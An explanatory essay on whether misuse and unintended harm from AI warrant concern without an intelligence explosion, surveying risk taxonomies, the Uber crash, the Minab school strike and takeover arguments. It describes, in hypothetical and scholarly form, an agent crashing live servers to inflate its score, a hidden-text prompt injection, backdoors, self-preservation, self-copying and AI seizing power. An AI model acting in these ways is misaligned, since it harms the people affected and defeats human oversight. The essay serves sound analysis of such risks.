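# Misuse and unintended consequences of powerful AI, and why they warrant concern even without a singularity

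## What do misuse, unintended consequences and a singularity mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do serious harm through misuse, when a person uses a capable system for a harmful purpose, or through unintended consequences, when a system does damage that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Writers on AI have often treated both dangers as part of a larger prediction, the singularity, in which machines design better machines in a runaway loop and far surpass human ability. Many people find that prediction far-fetched, and some of them dismiss the two dangers as well.

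Powerful AI means systems that match or beat skilled people at many tasks of economic or military importance. Such systems need not be superintelligent, that is, far more capable than any human.

### How current systems work

Nearly all leading AI systems are built on a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units and so determine what the network does. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and the algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training,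 developers refine the base model with more specialised examples and with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they have to test the model to find out what it has learned.

A chatbot is a model of this kind that people use through a text box. It returns an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent is the same sort of model connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line and a store of notes. It makes a plan, takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, perhaps hundreds of times, with little human input. This change is important for both misuse and unintended consequences, because the model's output can take effect without a person first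 deciding what to do with it.

The research group METR measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take human professionals. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the length at which agents succeed about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A 50% success rate is too low for most real work, and the result may not hold in other fields. Still, as of December 2026, the best public agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, they can solve problems much harder than the olympiad problems on which AI first reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

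Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to late 2025, call the uneven abilities of AI systems "jagged". Systems that answered graduate-level science questions also invented references, miscounted objects in pictures and did poorly at household work when they controlled robots.

### One agent, two kinds of harm

Some AI agents can find security flaws in software. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In rough outline, such an agent reads a program's code, looks for a programming mistake that might let an outsider in, sends the program an input designed to exploit the mistake, and checks the response. If the program crashes or exposes data it should have protected, the agent records a confirmed flaw and continues searching.

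Suppose a thief gets hold of this agent and directs it at a hospital's network. By morning it has found a way in. The thief copies the patient records, locks the hospital out of its machines and demands money. The agent did what he wanted. This is misuse, which is harm that a person or group in command of an AI system intends, or knowingly accepts, when using it. The thief may not want operations to be cancelled, but if he foresees that they will be and goes ahead anyway, they count as misuse too.

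Suppose an honest security firm runs the same agent on the same network, at the hospital's request, and tells it to confirm as many serious flaws as it can over a weekend. The hospital has set up test copies of its systems, but the live systems have more flaws, so the agent moves on to those. It confirms one flaw by crashing the server that holds the appointment records, logs a success and starts on the next machine. By Monday half the hospital's systems are down. Unintended consequences are harms like this, caused by an AI system's behaviour, that neither its developer nor its user wanted.

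The weekend could have gone wrong for either of two reasons. The agent may have confused two network addresses and treated a live server as a test copy, a mistake a tired technician might make. Or it may have had correct information about which machines were live and crashed them anyway, because its target was a count of confirmed flaws that ignored outages. The second case would be misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend. A more capable agent would be less likely to confuse the addresses, but if its goal were wrong, it would get through more of the network in the same time.

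The hospital might lose the same records whether the thief or the firm was in charge. Some cases fall between misuse and unintended consequences, such as a firm that had seen the agent crash live servers before and ran it anyway. Bengio and colleagues draw much the same division, between misuse and malfunctions. They add a third group, systemic risks such as job losses, which come from widespread use of AI, and warn that the groups overlap.

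### From self-improvement to singularity

The agent in the hospital story doesn't need to build a better agent. The idea that machines might do so goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same in turn, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

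Good was hopeful about this. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Several later authors end the quotation just before that condition.

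Good's argument contains two distinct ideas. Recursive self-improvement is AI designing better AI, which designs better AI in turn. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until AI far surpasses people in a short time. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of AI takes two years to design a successor 10% more capable than itself. Capability would grow a hundredfold after 49 generations, but that would take about a century, which is too slow to be an intelligence explosion.

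The gains may also shrink. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Capability keeps improving in this case but never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that Good's reasoning depends on a "proportionality thesis": that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

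If faster computers also speed up the designers of the next ones, each doubling of speed would take half as long as the last. If the first took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series would fit within four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but speed may still increase a great deal before reaching the physical limit.

More recent accounts describe the loop in terms of an industry. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish AI that improves AI software, AI that designs better computer chips, and AI-run robots that build more chips. The delays differ a lot, from about three months to train a new leading model to years to build a chip factory. In each case, they say progress accelerates if doubling the input to research more than doubles the output. AI companies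 already hand a growing share of their research to AI, but people dispute whether this is the start of the loop.

The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later recalled. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word "singularity" its present association with superhuman minds, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. That paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), describes a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, it will be much faster, and people will be unable to foresee where it leads. He wrote that he would be surprised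 if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

Good's claim is about a process, while Vinge's is about the limits of prediction. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people conflate these claims with a third, which he links to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that technological change accelerates along smooth and predictable curves. In their strong forms the three conflict. Someone who thinks the world after superhuman AI is wholly unpredictable cannot also chart its progress to 2099. Chalmers takes Good's explosion to be the core meaning, and that is the meaning that matters for judging risk. In this sense, the singularity is the break in history that an intelligence explosion is supposed to bring, though the word is also used for the whole runaway scenario.

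Vinge's view helps explain why the dangers of AI became associated with this scenario. He thought that a machine of Good's kind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, that attempts to confine it would fail, and that human extinction was one possible result. On this account the runaway causes the danger, so a reader who doubts the runaway may reasonably feel free to ignore the danger.

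Vinge, who did most to popularise the singularity, did not think that a world without one would be safe. In his talk notes *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined a future in which programmers never learn to exploit their ever more powerful hardware and strong AI never arrives. His examples of what might still go wrong include a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system that brings a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. He also asked how close technology was to giving "irritable individuals the power to kill us all". The first is an unintended consequence and the second is misuse, though not necessarily of AI. Both are a novelist's speculations, not evidence of how likely such events are.

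### Three readings of "no singularity"

People who say there will be no singularity can mean quite different things.

**Steady progress** is the mildest reading, in which AI keeps improving through human effort. Researchers may use AI heavily in their work, but the gains do not build on themselves and accelerate. AI could still overtake people in one field after another. This reading is close to "progress continues", one of four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that Bengio and colleagues set out. In that scenario, AI systems complete many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month, while people typically give the high-level directions. The OECD compares this scenario to Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years for five decades.

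**Plateau.** AI might instead level off near human ability. Chalmers suggests that people might already be close to the upper limit of intelligence, or might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He finds neither very plausible, but a plateau could also have more ordinary causes, such as a shortage of data, energy or money. An example of this level is the middle path in the Government Office for Science scenarios, where AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain areas.

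The strongest denial of a singularity is a **standstill**, in which AI stays at today's level (December 2026). The OECD compares its "progress stalls" scenario to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then settled at about 500 knots. Even in a standstill, the effects of AI would not be fixed, because companies could keep connecting the same models to more tools and more of the economy. The Government Office for Science expects gains from this even if progress slows sharply.

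The published scenarios match these readings only roughly because they stop at 2030. Slow progress until then would be compatible with an intelligence explosion in 2050, and Chalmers's version of the argument allows for a timescale of centuries. Even the OECD's fastest scenario, "progress accelerates", reaches only systems comparable to human remote workers by 2030, well short of what Good or Vinge had in mind.

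Of the three, a standstill is the hardest test for anyone who thinks AI is dangerous, because they can't appeal to future capabilities. A harm that is possible at a standstill may still be less likely under steady progress, since better AI would help a hospital's defenders as well as the thief.

Misuse and unintended behaviour can clearly cause harm on the scale of one hospital without the runaway loop. It is uncertain whether they could do damage on the scale of a pandemic, a crippled power grid or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems if AI improves only at the pace people can manage, levels off near human ability, or never gets better than it is now.

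## How is misuse told apart from unintended harm, and where does the line fail?

The thief and the security firm in the hospital story are easy to tell apart because the thief wanted the damage and the firm did not. Many real cases are harder to classify, and writers on AI risk have revised their categories several times over the past ten years to account for them.

### From two categories to four

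Karnofsky (2016), in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out three groups of risk while the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, was deciding how much effort to put into AI. Misuse risks came from powerful technology in the hands of "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". Accident risks came from capable systems that pursue their goals in unexpected ways, perhaps because programmers specified something other than what they meant, or because the system failed to notice that its circumstances had changed. The third group, "other risks", came from the widespread use of AI, with lost jobs as the main example. Karnofsky gave this group less priority because he expected the harm to be gradual, less extreme and less neglected. He also thought that sudden, rapid progress in AI could amplify the risks, which is a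 weaker claim than that they depend on it.

In 2017, the AI company DeepMind used the heading "misuse and unintended consequences" when it opened a research unit on ethics and society. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) started from the premise that AI should remain under "meaningful human control". "Unintended consequences" is a broader term than "accident", which suggests a single event such as a crash. It also covers unwanted harm that a system does day after day in normal operation.

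By 2019 the division into misuse and accidents was standard. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, complained that it draws attention to "the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, which ran as designed. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but technology could clearly contribute to a disaster in this way.

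Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this structural risk: harm that comes from the incentives and competition a technology creates, with no single culprit or malfunction. One sign is that the danger would stay about the same if any one person had behaved differently. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. AI might create this kind of risk for nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second might escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate, even if neither had connected AI to a weapon.

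DeepMind, by then merged into Google DeepMind, published a scheme with four areas in 2025. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. As Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define them in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the areas are:

- misuse, when a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent
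- misalignment, when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend
- mistakes, when the system does not know that its output will cause harm, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance
- structural risks, which changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" to cover much more than a conscious plan. They count a harm as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, where researchers could in principle find it, even if the model could not put that cause into words. A loan-scoring model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned in this sense. A chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral, because the missing fact was in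 the outside world. Testers can therefore find misalignment by examining the model itself, but for the other three areas they also have to study the setting in which people use it.

Bengio and colleagues returned to three groups in 2026. Their "malfunctions" include invented facts and faulty code as well as loss of control, so their top-level categories don't separate mistakes from misalignment. Their systemic risks include "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system's output without checking it enough. The labels also vary between sources. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the danger of large-scale harm, and Google DeepMind (2025), in a blog post announcing its four areas, used "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes".

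These schemes do not separate risks cleanly. Shah and colleagues write that theirs is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave some things out. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company that built it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit neatly into any one category.

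### A test with two questions

Most cases can be sorted by whether anyone in command of the system intended or knowingly accepted the harm, and whether the system did what people asked. What they asked has to include what they meant, including limits that any sensible listener would take for granted. Otherwise, the agent that crashed a hospital's live servers to raise its count of confirmed flaws would count as having done what it was asked.

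| | The system did what people asked | The system did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in command intended or accepted the harm | Misuse: a thief's agent locks a hospital out of its computers | Misuse mixed with unintended harm: the agent also shuts down an ambulance service that the thief never mentioned |
| Nobody in command intended or accepted the harm | Often structural risk: an AI system tracks a rival's submarines, and the frightened rival escalates | Mistake or misalignment: a security firm's agent crashes a live server |

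Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent, which suits a company trying to protect its product from its customers. Their definition excludes a developer that turns its own model on the public, and a government that does so with the developer's approval. The test in the table counts both as misuse because its first question covers "anyone in command".

### The Uber crash

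In early 2018 a self-driving car Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

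None of the engineers wanted anyone to die, but they made the car less safe on purpose, and with the brake off it behaved as they had set it up to. That puts the case in the same cell of the table as the submarines, although most people would call it an accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay written with Jess Whittlestone, describes the crash as partly an accident and partly a result of bad incentives. It recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, instead of as a separate category.

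One reader of the essay objected to calling the crash an accident, since the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety. The discussion then turned to how the law grades blame. From most to least blame, the levels are harm a person intends, harm they know will follow as a side effect, recklessness (they know it might happen), negligence (they should have known), and accidents nobody could have expected them to foresee. The first two levels correspond to misuse. The other three cover unintended harm, but people are still to blame for recklessness and negligence. Uber's engineers were probably reckless or negligent, depending on what they knew. A security firm that ran its agent again after seeing it crash live servers would be reckless.

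The ladder also shows where the first question becomes hard to answer. Someone who is certain harm will follow has accepted the harm, while someone who thinks there is a 1% chance has accepted only a risk, but no set percentage separates the two.

### Hijacked agents and overeager accomplices

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to find a hotel. One of the web pages it visits contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading the page to forward the user's emails to a certain address. A language model receives its user's request and the page's text as one stream of words, so the agent may treat the hidden text as another instruction to follow and send the emails.

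For the woman, this is a malfunction, because she wanted a hotel and the agent did something else, but the agent did exactly what the attacker asked. The test gives a clear answer only once we decide who was in command. Shah and colleagues quote an earlier definition of malicious use that covers anyone who "compromises an AI system" to undermine someone else's security, and Grey and Segerie also classify attacks on AI systems as misuse. That seems right, since the attacker took command of the agent and intended the harm. But he could take command only because the agent failed to tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, which is a defect the developer needs to fix.

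Suppose a thief tells his AI agent to lock one hospital's records, and it also shuts down the ambulance service. It makes sense to classify each harm separately. Locking the records is misuse and shutting down the ambulance service is unintended harm, though a court might well hold him responsible for both.

Rob Bensinger raised a much larger version of this case in the discussion under Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or something comparably final. In his example, someone tries to use AI to become dictator but fails to get the system to pursue his goals. Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the man's goals make no difference if he cannot achieve any of them. That reasoning works for a total failure but fits the thief less well, since he got part of what he wanted.

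### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. Reports put the death toll at 150 to 175, including at least 123 children (Erfan 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled Palantir platform that handles intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

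The cause of the strike is in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired US general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) claim more than the known evidence supports. Officials told Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review, which reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on the AI system had all contributed. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The US military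 had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) appeared in September, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The strike's category depends on which version of the facts is true. If Maven worked from old data that did not show a school, the software made a mistake of the kind Shah and colleagues describe. They think mistakes by AI are generally unlikely to cause severe harm, but they name military use as an exception, because competition may lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. If officers approved the target because the pace of the campaign left no time to check it, the cause was at least partly structural. Speaking of the war in general, former officials told O'Connor that AI systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable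 to keep up. If someone who approved the strike knew that children were in the building, it was misuse. Choosing between these versions requires evidence of what people knew at the time, which the public does not have.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures. According to The Yeshiva World, one of the changes is to use more AI to verify intelligence.

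### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks that most of the risk of extinction from AI is structural, as with climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation prevents it, as he thinks normally happens with any technology whose harms fall on outsiders. Krueger dislikes the word "accident" because it makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and so excuses developers who "should have known better". He says "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

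Several people who replied understood "accident" differently. John Wentworth wrote that he associates the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" was the word that implied nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still worried that blaming the developer makes people think the solution is for developers to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful.

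Steven Byrnes defended the distinction because he wanted to separate an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Newcomers, he said, often assume he means the second even after he has repeatedly told them he means the first. But he agreed that some cases fit neither category. Two countries might each order their AI systems to win a war, and humanity might die in the crossfire. This could happen even if the systems did what the generals wanted and neither side was especially wicked.

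Krueger later explained that he objected mainly to treating "misuse" and "accident" as a dichotomy, and he suggested that "unintentional" would usually be better than "accident". That change settles much of the argument, because unintended harm can be anything from blameless to reckless. But it doesn't answer his main complaint, because someone who asks only whether Uber's engineers meant to hurt anyone will still miss that they were trying to impress their chief executive.

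### Ngo's argument about agents

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) argues that the distinction between misuse and unintended harm made sense while AI was a tool, but he would now drop it. A criminal using a chatbot still has to carry out the crime himself, whereas an agent can do it for him once instructed. A misaligned agent might take the same steps without any instruction, so the two cases would look the same "except for the very first bit". An investigator reading a hospital's logs, for example, would see the same scans and break-ins either way.

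Ngo adds that much of the technical work is the same for misuse and unintended harm. A company needs many of the same tools to monitor its users for misuse and its models for misbehaviour. Someone might plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden switch that makes it behave quite differently when given certain inputs, or the model might develop a similar switch in training. In both cases, researchers have to find those inputs.

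Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. People who worry about terrorists making biological weapons may want to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. If the worry is about governments making such weapons, they may instead favour open models, since governments will have capable AI anyway and open models could help everyone else defend themselves. Ngo therefore proposes a single category, the "misaligned coalition", for any group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately.

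He is most persuasive about the early stages of an attack, when a hospital has to get the intruder out of its network before it can find out who, if anyone, sent it. Afterwards, it matters a great deal whether a person gave the first instruction. The police can arrest a thief who gave it, but if nobody did, other copies of the same agent may do the same thing elsewhere, and the developer has to repair or withdraw the model. The idea of a coalition seizing power also doesn't cover the Uber crash or an agent that confuses two network addresses. A single category could also hide a conflict between the two dangers, since *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current methods of aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

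### What the distinction is still good for

The best reason to keep asking about intent is that it affects what people should do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats intent as one of seven features of a risk. Another is whether the AI succeeded at something unwanted or failed at something wanted. For intentional harm, he lists measures such as checking customers' identities, disrupting malicious users and protecting models from theft. An identity check would not have saved the pedestrian whom Uber's car killed. For unintentional harm, he lists clearer accountability and analysis of why systems failed, but analysing failures won't stop a thief whose agent works perfectly.

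Misuse and misalignment also require different evidence. Researchers measure misuse by comparing what a malicious person can do with and without AI, and they look for misalignment by watching how a system behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. A model that obeyed every user perfectly could do very well on tests for misalignment but prove extremely dangerous on tests for misuse.

Misuse and unintended harm may also depend on an intelligence explosion to different degrees. A thief needs an agent that can beat one hospital's defences. People would permanently lose control of an AI system only if it kept getting past everyone trying to stop it, which probably takes far more ability.

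## Which parts of the case for concern depend on an intelligence explosion?

The best-known argument that AI could bring catastrophe on everyone comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is an argument about misalignment. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reconstructs it at length, and a short version runs:

1. Once AI can improve AI, it will quickly become far more capable than people.
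2. The first system to do so will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world.
3. That system's goals will not be ours, and it will pursue them at our expense.
4. Unless someone has taken precautions that work, humanity will therefore die out or permanently lose control of its future.

Without the first premise, an intelligence explosion, the conclusion no longer follows, though it could still be true. The premise about goals is unaffected, since a system could have the wrong goals however slowly people built it. The premise about a decisive advantage loses the most support, because the sudden rise was the reason to expect one system to get far ahead of everyone else. Anyone who rejects the explosion but is still concerned has to explain how else AI could gain that much power, or show that far less power would still justify the concern.

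The argument doesn't cover misuse, because a human attacker supplies the goal. He can do harm without an intelligence explosion, though one might give him much stronger tools.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat an intelligence explosion and the pursuit of power by AI as separate problems, though either can lead to the other. A misaligned system might improve itself to gain power, or people might start the self-improvement and end up with a powerful misaligned system.

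### Krakovna's six points

By 2015, sceptics were dismissing the danger from general AI along with the idea of an intelligence explosion. The machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna objected in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015). She called an explosion relatively likely, but said she would expect general AI to threaten human existence even if she "knew for sure that intelligence explosion were impossible". Of her six reasons, four concern an AI's goals or behaviour, and two concern how it would gain the power to act on those goals.

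Krakovna's clearest example of unintended consequences involved a very simple system. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best ones, to design an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. The algorithm instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up the required oscillating signal from nearby computers. The algorithm did not improve itself, so the problem exists without an intelligence explosion. Her further claim, that a general AI would produce far worse surprises, depends on how much power people give it.

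Krakovna also argued that it is hard to tell a machine what people value. If someone asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible and forgets to mention pedestrians, the car's goal doesn't include avoiding them. This argument no longer holds up well, because Krakovna pictured programmers writing common sense and ethics in code, whereas developers now train models on huge amounts of human writing. As Collier observes in *More Was Possible*, that writing carries human values and ways of thinking. A leading chatbot can easily explain why a passenger in a hurry would still want the car to avoid pedestrians.

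Her next point, that a system may understand what people want without adopting it as a goal, has held up better. People understand that evolution favoured the taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, and they eat sweets anyway. Whether AI systems have a similar gap between what they understand and what they pursue depends on their training and has little to do with the speed of progress.

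Instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and gathering resources, are goals that help with almost any other goal. Krakovna overstated the case when she wrote that sufficiently advanced systems would develop them by default whatever their objective. Bales and colleagues cite a philosopher who found that some of the proposed instrumental goals plausibly hold for a wide range of agents and others do not. Another critic points out that the goals future systems actually have will matter more than the goals they could have had. A third doubts that an AI would want to improve itself, since it might be unable to control what its successor wanted. If he is right, an AI could seek money and computers but have good reason not to start an intelligence explosion.

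Krakovna pointed first to human incentives to explain how AI could become so powerful. Companies and governments want the most capable AI they can get as soon as possible, and she saw no reason to think that the limit lies at human level. Ordinary competition would then lead to the same result as an intelligence explosion, only more slowly. This argument is reasonable if progress continues steadily, but it doesn't apply if AI levels off near human ability or stays where it is now.

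Krakovna's last reason was that containment is hard. A general AI on the internet could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them. It would need to be very good at hacking but not at everything else. She advised developers to keep systems near human level off the internet, and she expected many researchers to find this too inconvenient. Companies have since made internet access a selling point of their agents. Still, an AI that has copied itself would need to do much more to dominate the world, and the largest models need specialised hardware, which defenders can look for.

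Krakovna therefore explains why an AI might act against people better than she explains how it would succeed. She did reply to those who think slower progress would let humans stay in control, arguing that academia and governments may be too slow to keep up with an AI that reaches human level or beyond "over months or even years". But Bostrom also allows for a rise of that length, which he calls "moderate", and still expects it to put one project far ahead. So her reply works best against people who expect a fairly slow explosion. If AI took decades to pass human ability, she would need more evidence that institutions couldn't adapt.

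### Gaining power without an explosion

Alex Mennen argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion starts when an AI becomes sufficiently better than human researchers at designing AI, whereas a decisive advantage comes when it becomes sufficiently better than humanity at achieving its goals in the world. These are different skills, and tasks that seem similar to people often differ greatly in difficulty for machines. If seizing power is the easier of the two, an AI could do that first and might never set off an explosion.

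Mennen offered this only as a possibility. AI in 2017 could not design AI well, so he thought the task might be unusually hard for machines. Meanwhile, a system somewhat better than people in a few fields might notice a weakness that no human would think to exploit. It might also be so good at some other kind of engineering that it could build machines to outcompete people, if it could get the materials.

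Events have not followed this order so far. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026 reports that agents at AI companies now write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas. No AI has come close to seizing power. Mennen's reasoning still holds, because helping with AI research is not the same as an intelligence explosion, but he can no longer support it by saying that AI is bad at this research.

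The year before, Kaj Sotala had argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI could gain such an advantage through an attack in some field, such as biological warfare, that human defences could not stop. It would not have to outclass people at everything. Sotala drew on the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. If attack is that much easier than defence, a small edge might be enough, and it would hardly matter how far intelligence can rise above the human level.

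Schneier also says that society usually wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to bring it down. Sotala saw a serious obstacle for the AI. If it destroyed civilisation, it would lose the power stations it runs on, so it would have to be able to rebuild. One reader replied that this obstacle protects people less as they automate more of their infrastructure. Sotala added that if an AI thought people were about to destroy it, it might attack without being sure it could rebuild.

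Sotala's later essay *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* keeps Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for the ability to achieve complete world domination. It also defines a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", as enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to society, where a catastrophe does serious damage worldwide and kills at least ten million people. An AI could cause a catastrophe by succeeding only once, even if it lost control of everything a week later, whereas to dominate the world it would have to beat everyone and stay ahead of them.

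How capable an AI would need to be to cause a catastrophe depends on the world's defences. Sotala concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but he notes that anyone authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal would need no more than human intelligence to start a world war. Access can therefore matter as much as ability. Sotala suggests that people might give an AI access for profit, under pressure from competitors, out of ethical conviction, or because they trust it. An AI that officially only advises a company could end up running it if its advice had always been right and managers feared losing their jobs if they ignored it.

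It is less obvious why an AI would attack when it was likely to lose. Sotala imagines several misaligned systems that each attack early in case a stronger one moves first, and some do terrible damage before people contain them. This is possible, but it requires systems that reason shrewdly about their rivals and still find no better option than a desperate attack. His "gradual takeover" scenario requires less. Companies and governments hand AI systems one function after another because the systems work well, until nobody can do without them. This looks more like structural risk than Bostrom's story, because it involves no attack or escape.

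### What disappears with the explosion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." In her 2025 review of the book, Collier argues that this claim depends on a sudden leap. If the dangerous system differs completely from everything before it, studying today's models is useless and people can't recover from a first mistake. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people can learn from mistakes with weaker systems. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review by denying that his arguments need a fast takeoff.

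His defenders fairly point out that, however gradual the progress, there will be a first system capable of taking over, and nobody can practice on it beforehand. But under gradual progress, its developers would have worked with a slightly weaker system not long before. How much that helps depends on whether the two systems fail in similar ways. Collier expects them to be similar enough for the experience to be useful, and she says most people working on the problem agree.

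The claim that a single system would come to dominate is also much harder to defend without an intelligence explosion. Critics of Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with many competing projects that trade and steal technology from one another, and coalitions that form against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical analogies to argue that one project could pull ahead anyway. While working on an improved version, he decided that the original argument "made a big mistake" and added a note to the post saying so.

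People would not necessarily be safe if no single AI dominated. Mennen thought that if AI advanced slowly, several AIs, or even a great many, might gain a decisive advantage over humanity without gaining one over each other. They might keep each other in check, but not necessarily in ways that benefit people.

Mennen was fairly optimistic about the risk from AI without an intelligence explosion. An AI that tried to take power would exceed human ability by a smaller margin, so its plans would be more likely to fail. That would make it worth building barriers around the AI, whereas he thought there was almost no hope of containing one after an explosion. People would also see the danger coming, because AI abilities would rise more slowly, and they could leave more of the safety work until later. For that reason, he suggested that early research should concentrate on explosions, even though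 other disasters are possible.

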